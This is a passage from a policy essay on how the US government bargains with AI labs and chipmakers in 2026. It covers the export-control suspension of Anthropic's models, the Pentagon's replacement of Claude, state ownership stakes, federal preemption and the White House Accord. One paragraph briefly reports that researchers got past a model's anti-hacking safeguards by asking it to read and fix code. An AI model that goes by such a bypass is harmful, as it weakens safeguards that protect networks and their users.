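Both were a stretch. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country.

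The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Within hours, the company had turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order concerned only foreigners. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans on short notice. A customer's location does not reveal nationality, and a Canadian engineer in Boston counted as a foreign person. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that a foreign employee or contractor using such a tool might count as a deemed export.

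The government acted after an American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

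The company was defending its own product, so its statement is not enough to establish how dangerous the bypass was. Its warning about precedent is stronger, because no lab can rule out narrow ways around a model's safeguards. If any such bypass justified a recall, no lab could keep a capable model on the market.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The more powerful version therefore returned first, for a few users, while the version with more safeguards remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials wanted defenders to have the model's hacking capabilities and did not trust the safeguards meant to keep those capabilities from the public.

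Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

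Some of this required little change from Anthropic, which was already monitoring Fable for attacks, had started keeping customer data for 30 days to do so, and had worked with the government on tests before the launch. The commitment about future models was a larger concession because it gave officials a say over products that did not yet exist. In return, Anthropic got back only what it had on 11 June. The exchange closely matches the earlier example of a government that gains a new power over exports and uses it to obtain something else.

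The government also had reasons to settle. American companies had lost access to the models too, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the order struck down. The agreement let Commerce avoid an early ruling on its legal theory. It also left Anthropic and its competitors unsure whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

Moving its servers abroad would not have helped Anthropic. It would still have been an American company supplying an American model to foreign persons, and more of its staff would probably have been foreign.

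### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced similar pressure that month but received no order. On 26 June, it introduced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this and that it expected a wider release within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Lutnick had reportedly warned him against releasing the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

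The request rested on the voluntary arrangement in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. But when OpenAI complied, Fable 5 had been off for two weeks, so Altman could tell what might happen if he refused, even without a letter. In the formula, a penalty that the government has just imposed on a rival lowers a firm's outside option almost as much as one imposed on the firm itself, and the government loses much less by it.

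OpenAI also had less at stake because it delayed a product that nobody was using yet, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already paying for. A government that wants to control models without harming its own companies will do better to ask for a delay before release than to order a recall afterwards.

Anthropic's two disputes with Washington are a rough test of prediction 4. In February, the company refused the Pentagon's demands, which put its Pentagon work at risk, but a court could quickly block most of the wider sanctions that followed. In June, it settled with Commerce in 18 days, because holding out meant it could not sell its two best models anywhere. The same firm, facing the same administration, gave way when its alternatives were worse. However, the demands also differed, and that may explain as much as the difference in alternatives. The Pentagon had asked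 Anthropic to give up limits that Amodei considered a matter of principle, while Commerce mostly asked for more of what the company was already doing.

### Who replaced Claude at the Pentagon

Claude was the first advanced model on classified networks, and for some time it was the only one the Pentagon relied on there. The government allowed six months to remove Claude because it was already part of military systems. The most important of these was the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs. Analysts use Maven to sort satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and they fed its data into Claude for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

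OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's designation, according to Circlo, a news digest. Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed one for its Grok model, although people who spoke to Axios doubted Grok was an equal substitute (ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). Google's Gemini was at first available only on unclassified systems. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected the switch to take more than a month.

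OpenAI's terms are less clear. Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" applied to every supplier, yet Circlo reports that OpenAI claimed to have kept the same restrictions Anthropic wanted. Both could be true if OpenAI's contract only repeats what the law already forbids. If OpenAI got limits that go beyond the law, the Pentagon gave a new supplier limits it had refused an existing one, and Anthropic's alternatives cannot explain why it lost the work. The claim comes from OpenAI itself through an unreliable source, so it is weak evidence without the contract.

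The Pentagon missed its late-August deadline for removing Claude. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had been finished "months ago" (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk received the same confirmation (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

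Several people familiar with the work disputed this account of Maven, telling the BBC that Claude was still in it a week earlier, helping with intelligence and with operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their version seems more likely than Michael's, although they are anonymous and some are contractors who may have preferred Claude. Michael was speaking while the D.C. Circuit was still deciding the case, when it suited the Pentagon to show that it could manage without Anthropic. The BBC also had several sources, and the Pentagon did not confirm the end of its use of Anthropic's tools until the BBC asked about their claims.

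Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* had predicted part of the difficulty, which is that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but people who have learned to rely on the old one need much longer to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

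Officials were removing Anthropic's older technology, but one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including the newer Mythos models, throughout the dispute. If so, the department was relying on Anthropic's most powerful product while excluding the company as a security risk. Lutnick's decision in June to release Mythos to defenders of critical infrastructure before anyone else is stronger evidence that parts of the government still wanted something only Anthropic could provide.

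### How much several suppliers are worth

Michael concluded from the affair that the Pentagon should never again depend on one model. A defense ministry can install three models side by side and shift work between them. A host state with a single foreign mining company usually lacks this option. It can look for another operator, but only one company can run a mine at a time, and production may stop during the change.

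The bargaining formula gives a rough idea of what that is worth. Suppose a lab's model is worth 5 a month to the government over a 20-month contract, so that *S* is 100. A rival's model is 80 per cent as useful and takes seven months to install. Without a deal with the first lab, the government gets nothing for seven months and then 4 a month for 13 months, so *s* is 52. With *f* at 5, the first lab gets 26.5. If the rival's model is already installed, *s* is 80 and the first lab gets 12.5. All of these numbers except the seven months are invented.

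| How useful the rival's model is | First lab gets if installation takes seven months | First lab gets if the rival is already installed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent as useful | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| Half as useful | 36.25 | 27.5 |

A large lead in capability can make up for the loss. The lab whose rival is only half as useful gets 27.5 even with that rival already installed, slightly more than a lab with a small lead gets from a seven-month delay.

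The delay may have given Anthropic less protection than the table suggests, because being hard to remove helps a supplier only if it can threaten to withdraw. Anthropic could not switch Claude off and had offered to help with the handover, so the Pentagon never had to do without a model. If the government can keep using the first lab's model for the seven months, *s* rises to 87 and the lab gets only 9.

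Anthropic's leverage was that it could withhold the next version of its model. An unchanged model loses value as competitors improve theirs, so a lab has more power over a customer that wants its future models than over one satisfied with the model it has. This fits Kobrin's findings on manufacturing.

Officials' statements make it hard to judge how large a lead Anthropic had. Michael claimed that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster than both. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that it let him do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let him build agents, so his comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

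Michael also said that the leading lab changes every month, or even every week. If he is right, a lead in general capability lasts for less time than it took to remove Claude. A lab could then keep the government as a customer for half a year after losing its lead. Once the government has several models installed, a lab that regains the lead can win work back quickly. Terms would depend more on the latest test results than on the lab's past investment.

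Anthropic would have been in a much stronger position if the labs had held out together in February. OpenAI's agreement, if it came within hours as reported, suggests there was little chance of this.

Prediction 3 therefore needs a qualification when a government deals with its own labs. Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon even though the Pentagon never learned to build anything like Claude, because the government could buy from a competitor. Fagre and Wells had already found that competition weakened foreign firms in the same way. For some purposes the government had no equal substitute for Mythos, and officials kept using it while trying to exclude the company that made it.

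Even an unmatched model does not protect a lab from every branch of its government. Officials wanted Mythos for American networks because it was good at finding security flaws, and the government issued the order of 12 June because it feared foreigners would gain the same capability. The Commerce Department could restrict Anthropic's exports without having an alternative supplier, whereas the Pentagon needed one before it could stop buying from the company.

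## How security interests and political alliances change the terms

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos for use by the defenders of American networks while the Pentagon was excluding its maker as a security risk. Vernon's model treats the state as a single bargainer, so it doesn't account for agencies that act at odds with each other. A government also depends on supporters, and the terms it offers a firm depend partly on which supporters will gain. Historians have studied such coalitions of supporters closely, but mostly in cases where the targeted firm was foreign.

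### Allies against a foreign firm

Bucheli and Decker draw on selectorate theory, the idea that every ruler, elected or not, stays in power by rewarding a particular group of supporters. Foreign property gives the ruler jobs, shares and contracts to hand out. Who receives them depends on how well established the nation state is, how strong its unions are and how much political influence local business owners have.

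In Mexico, the government's allies changed over time. Porfirio Díaz, who ruled for most of 1876 to 1910, shared the gains from foreign oil with a small circle, and his son sat on the board of the British oil firm Pearson. Later presidents turned to the unions. In 1938, oil workers went on strike for higher wages, and the companies defied a Supreme Court ruling in the workers' favor. President Lázaro Cárdenas then nationalized the industry, and the new state oil company became an important base of his support.

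Nigerian business owners lobbied for a 1972 decree that made foreigners sell shares to Nigerians. Demand for the shares far exceeded supply, and by some estimates about twenty individuals and families took most of them. In Zambia, officials benefited. Young professionals first got well-paid jobs in the state companies that oversaw the copper mines. In 1973, the government moved that oversight to its ministries, which gave established civil servants control.

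All seven countries in the comparison expropriated foreign firms, so the comparison cannot show how often governments with the same allies left such firms alone. Bucheli and Decker also exclude "creeping expropriation", in which a government reduces a firm's profits through taxes and regulation. Most of what a home government does to an AI lab would fall into this category.

### Who would help against a domestic lab

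A government that acts against a domestic firm has to look for allies among people who may already work for the firm, invest in it or vote with its owners.

| Possible ally | Reward when the target was foreign | Position when the target is an American AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Organized labor | Better pay and secure jobs in a state company | Lab staff are few and well paid, and the unions with a grievance represent workers elsewhere |
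| Business owners | The foreigners' shares or customers | Rival labs can take over contracts, but investors and customers may lose |
| Officials or the ruling party | Jobs and control of revenue | Control over releases, exports and military use, for which agencies compete |
| The wider public | Pride in national ownership | No foreigner to expel, but many people distrust AI |

Lab workers have so far sided with the labs. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, although their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Unions elsewhere are more critical of the industry. In June 2026, they were among the critics of a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That put them in conflict with federal politicians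 as well as the companies, so a government hostile to one lab cannot count on their support.

Companies were divided too. OpenAI took on classified work as Anthropic lost it, while Microsoft supported Anthropic in court. Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and is a large Pentagon supplier, so it had its own reasons to oppose the sanctions.

Retired military leaders also backed Anthropic, while the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, backed the Pentagon. Both groups want a strong military, so ties to the current administration seem to explain the split at least as well as views on defense do.

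The public may be the most important potential ally. Bucheli and Decker use "psychic gain", the economist Albert Breton's term, for the satisfaction people take in national ownership even when it brings them no money. Attacking a domestic lab gives the public little of that satisfaction. But two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A government could therefore lose few votes by being hard on an unpopular domestic industry, an advantage that prediction 5 limits to foreign targets.

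### What shared security aims do

The government and the labs both want the United States to stay ahead of China. This shared aim seems to make the government less willing to regulate the industry as a whole but more willing to intervene against single firms. It has protected the industry from general rules, because President Trump cites competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down. It has also given officials grounds to control particular models and customers, as in the June export-control directive.

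Even where officials agree on the aim, they disagree about what it requires. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Of these, 225,000 were for Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Members of both parties in Congress want a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

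Huang's case tests how much security matters compared with a political alliance. He resigned on 12 November 2026, after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 17 November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to reinstate him. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reconsider, and the board had reinstated him by 23 November.

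A government that put counterintelligence first would probably not have done this. The obvious explanation is that Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump. Another is that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation, and a president who depends on a rising stock market had reason to want the chief executive back.

The alliance may not last. Five Democratic senators have demanded to know why Trump intervened, and their party will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists. A firm that relies on one politician for protection can lose that protection at an election, however strong its technology is.

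### Ownership as a measure of who is winning

The US government has done well in bargaining with American companies if success is measured by ownership, as it was in early tests of Vernon's model. It has announced 43 deals for shares, or for warrants it may convert into shares, since Trump's second term began, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

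Few of these deals involve AI developers. The table compares the largest deal, a stake in the chipmaker Intel, with a levy on chip exports and two proposals aimed at AI developers.

| Deal or proposal | Who proposed it | Terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, August 2025 | Trump administration | 9.9 per cent of the stock for $8.9 billion, no board seat | Complete |
| Revenue share on chip sales to China, August 2025 | Trump administration | 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips, later 25 per cent for the H200 | Nvidia has halted H200 shipments to China |
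| OpenAI donation, reported July 2026 | OpenAI | 5 per cent of the company, with other labs giving similar stakes | No agreement |
| Public ownership levy, June 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders | One-time tax of 50 per cent, payable in stock | Not law |

The Intel deal is the closest example of an obsolescing bargain between a firm and its home government. The government had already awarded Intel the $8.9 billion in grants, mostly to build chip factories in the United States. After Intel had begun building, the administration demanded shares in exchange for the money it had not yet paid. The government got the shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was about $24.80.

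Intel was also short of money and losing ground to competitors, so its outside option was poor whatever it had built. In return for the shares, the government dropped its right to part of the profits from factories it had already helped fund. Existing shareholders then did very well, so a falling ownership share is poor evidence that a firm's owners lost. By July 2026, Intel's stock had risen nearly 400 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, though other chip stocks rose too. The state's stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and later about $41 billion.

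The government also demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue after the company had invested. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier American export rules. In April 2025, the government stopped the sales, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could not easily sell elsewhere. In August, officials let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, down from the 20 per cent Trump said he had first asked for.

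The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law bars fees for export-license applications. But these limits gave Nvidia less protection than they seem to offer, because a company that wants a license has little reason to sue. The government has had little to collect from the H200 because none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

Control does not depend on ownership either. The US government owns about a tenth of Intel but has no seat on its board. The president got Nvidia's board to reverse its choice of chief executive, though the government has no comparable stake in the company.

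### Whether an offered stake is a loss

OpenAI's proposal looks odd in Vernon's model, because a firm is offering the state what the state usually has to demand. The bargaining formula helps explain why it might. Let *e* be the fraction of the firm that the state owns. Of the firm's payoff, *F*, the state now receives *eF* and the other owners keep the rest. If talks fail, the state also owns a fraction *e* of whatever the firm can earn elsewhere. Nash's rule then gives

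*F = (S − s + (1 − 2e)f) / (2(1 − e))*

This is the earlier formula for a government that cares about its firm's success, with *e* in place of *a*. The other owners' part of *F* simplifies to

*(S − s + f)/2 − ef*

Without the stake they would get *(S − s + f)/2*, so they lose only *ef*. With *S* at 100, *s* at 30 and *f* at 5, a 5 per cent stake costs them 0.25. The state collects as a shareholder most of what it would otherwise have demanded from the firm in other ways.

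| State's stake | Other owners get if officials count the state's dividends | Other owners get if officials ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 per cent | 37.25 | 35.6 |
| 50 per cent | 35 | 18.75 |

The second column assumes that the officials doing the bargaining value the dividends and can adjust everything else in return. The third assumes that they give the labs nothing in return. The Sanders levy would probably be closer to the third, since it is meant to take more from the labs, and Congress would be unlikely to compensate them with better terms.

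OpenAI's offer falls in between. Axios reports that the shares might go into investment accounts for American households, so the officials who decide about model releases would not control the dividends, though elected politicians might still want credit for them. At the $1.25 trillion valuation in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), a 5 per cent stake is worth $62.5 billion, or a little under $500 for each American household. Half the company would be worth about $4,800 per household.

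An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to win favor. The timing fits that view, because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely. But the offer cannot have begun as a way to secure that summer's release, because Sam Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, and OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April.

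It makes more sense as protection for the whole industry against something like the Sanders levy. Industry supporters of a public fund have discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent, and the aim is for other labs to match OpenAI. If they did, officials would have no financial reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals, but millions of voters would have a small reason to want all the labs to prosper. That would make it politically harder to harm them, though $500 would probably not change many votes.

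The stake would not bind the government to anything, and a later Congress could take more. The deal would probably need an act of Congress, whereas the Intel purchase used money Congress had already provided. Trump answered "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with *TIME*, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic has endorsed investment accounts for the public, but in July a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

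### Washington against the states

American AI firms also bargain with fifty state governments. In Washington, they have mainly asked for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The president supports this, but Congress so far does not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy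 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). In this case, a company and its national government were allies against another level of government in the same country.

Party loyalty does not predict which side politicians take on AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, the White House called it "unfixable", and it failed in the state senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

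Bills in the House show a change in what AI companies must accept in return for preemption of state laws. The June draft offered them a three-year freeze on state laws governing AI development in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the leading labs. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

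In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could then set stricter rules than the federal government, and the companies would lose most of what they wanted in exchange for accepting audits.

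The industry says different rules in each state are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At a debate on 1 December, the group's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies wanted consistent national rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum that states can exceed would not make the rules consistent.

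The companies' terms worsened between June and November, but their assets had not become noticeably harder to move in those five months. The midterm elections, which took place in between, are a better explanation.

### Company money in the midterms

AI companies disagreed about what to ask of politicians. Two networks of political groups together spent more than $110 million, partly against each other.

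| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and others |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Leading the Future did help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, spending $8 million against the $15 million Public First had spent supporting him. But Manny Rutinel and Scott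 Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won House seats with Public First's help.

The networks had trouble turning money into open support for AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics as both parties' voters turned against the industry. In September, Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

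On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. The industry's Republican allies would probably have done badly even if AI had been popular.

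Of everything the labs own, data centers most resemble Vernon's mine, because they are sunk assets. Unlike software, a data center has neighbors who may object to it, and the company cannot move it when they do. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that winning Democrats in Texas and Ohio, two centers of the building boom, campaigned on local unease about data centers. These buildings weakened the companies' position by creating opponents who vote, whereas Vernon's state gained power because the investor's assets were within its reach.

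The outcome also fits poorly with the structural power of business. Officials may depend on AI investment for growth, but many voters who live near it want less of it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor for dangerous behavior, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

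Trump presented the Accord as corporate "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and it seems to have no legal force. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). At the signing, Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

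On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that nothing the White House had published by then gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord.

The force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These are real steps, but each company still chooses its own auditor. Avani Desai, who runs an auditing firm, sees a "giant loophole"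 and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells this kind of assurance, but her question is fair.

The companies promised fairly little and avoided regulation, but they received no lasting protection, because a new president or Congress can ignore the agreement. Some industry leaders had asked Washington for regulation in the weeks before the Accord. Unlike the Accord, a federal statute would bind their competitors and could override state laws.

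The companies do not seem to have written the government's terms either. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's June order on voluntary model reviews. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the companies had not seen the details of the finished framework when officials invited them to a briefing on it.

Anthropic signed the Accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in that dispute, is one of the four officials leading the new force. Anthropic is a partner on some issues and an excluded supplier on others, much as the political bargaining model would predict.

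### Help abroad and what it costs

The US government is a more reliable ally to American AI firms abroad than at home. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, models and software to other countries, with help from federal lenders. At a summit in India in February 2026, American officials added a Tech Corps, more financing and work on technical standards, and rejected international governance of AI (Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026)). The summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk found close to the American position.

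American officials also pressure foreign governments over rules that the companies dislike. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That December, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions in response to EU digital rules. It named Mistral among the possible targets, so the US government was threatening a French AI lab on behalf of American firms.

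This supports the part of prediction 5 in which a home state protects its firms from hosts. A country that considers changing the terms for an American lab risks tariffs as well as the lab's departure. But the help comes with conditions. Export packages have to comply with American security controls, and the chip companies have had to offer part of their revenue for permission to sell to China. Under pressure over smuggling, Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

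Foreign partners also pay for AI infrastructure. When the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on an AI partnership in 2025, the Emirates promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. The two countries' joint working group first met on 26 March 2026, according to a State Department release carried by UAE Preferred. By then the Emirates was already backing OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon took part in the meeting, and on the same day Judge Lin blocked its sanctions against Anthropic.

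The government's two roles can undermine each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit in India that countries could use the best American technology and keep control of their own data. Four months later, customers around the world lost access to Fable because of a US government order. A foreign government that depends on an American model now has to consider that US officials can cut off its access, so it may ask the lab for a lower price or keep a second supplier ready.
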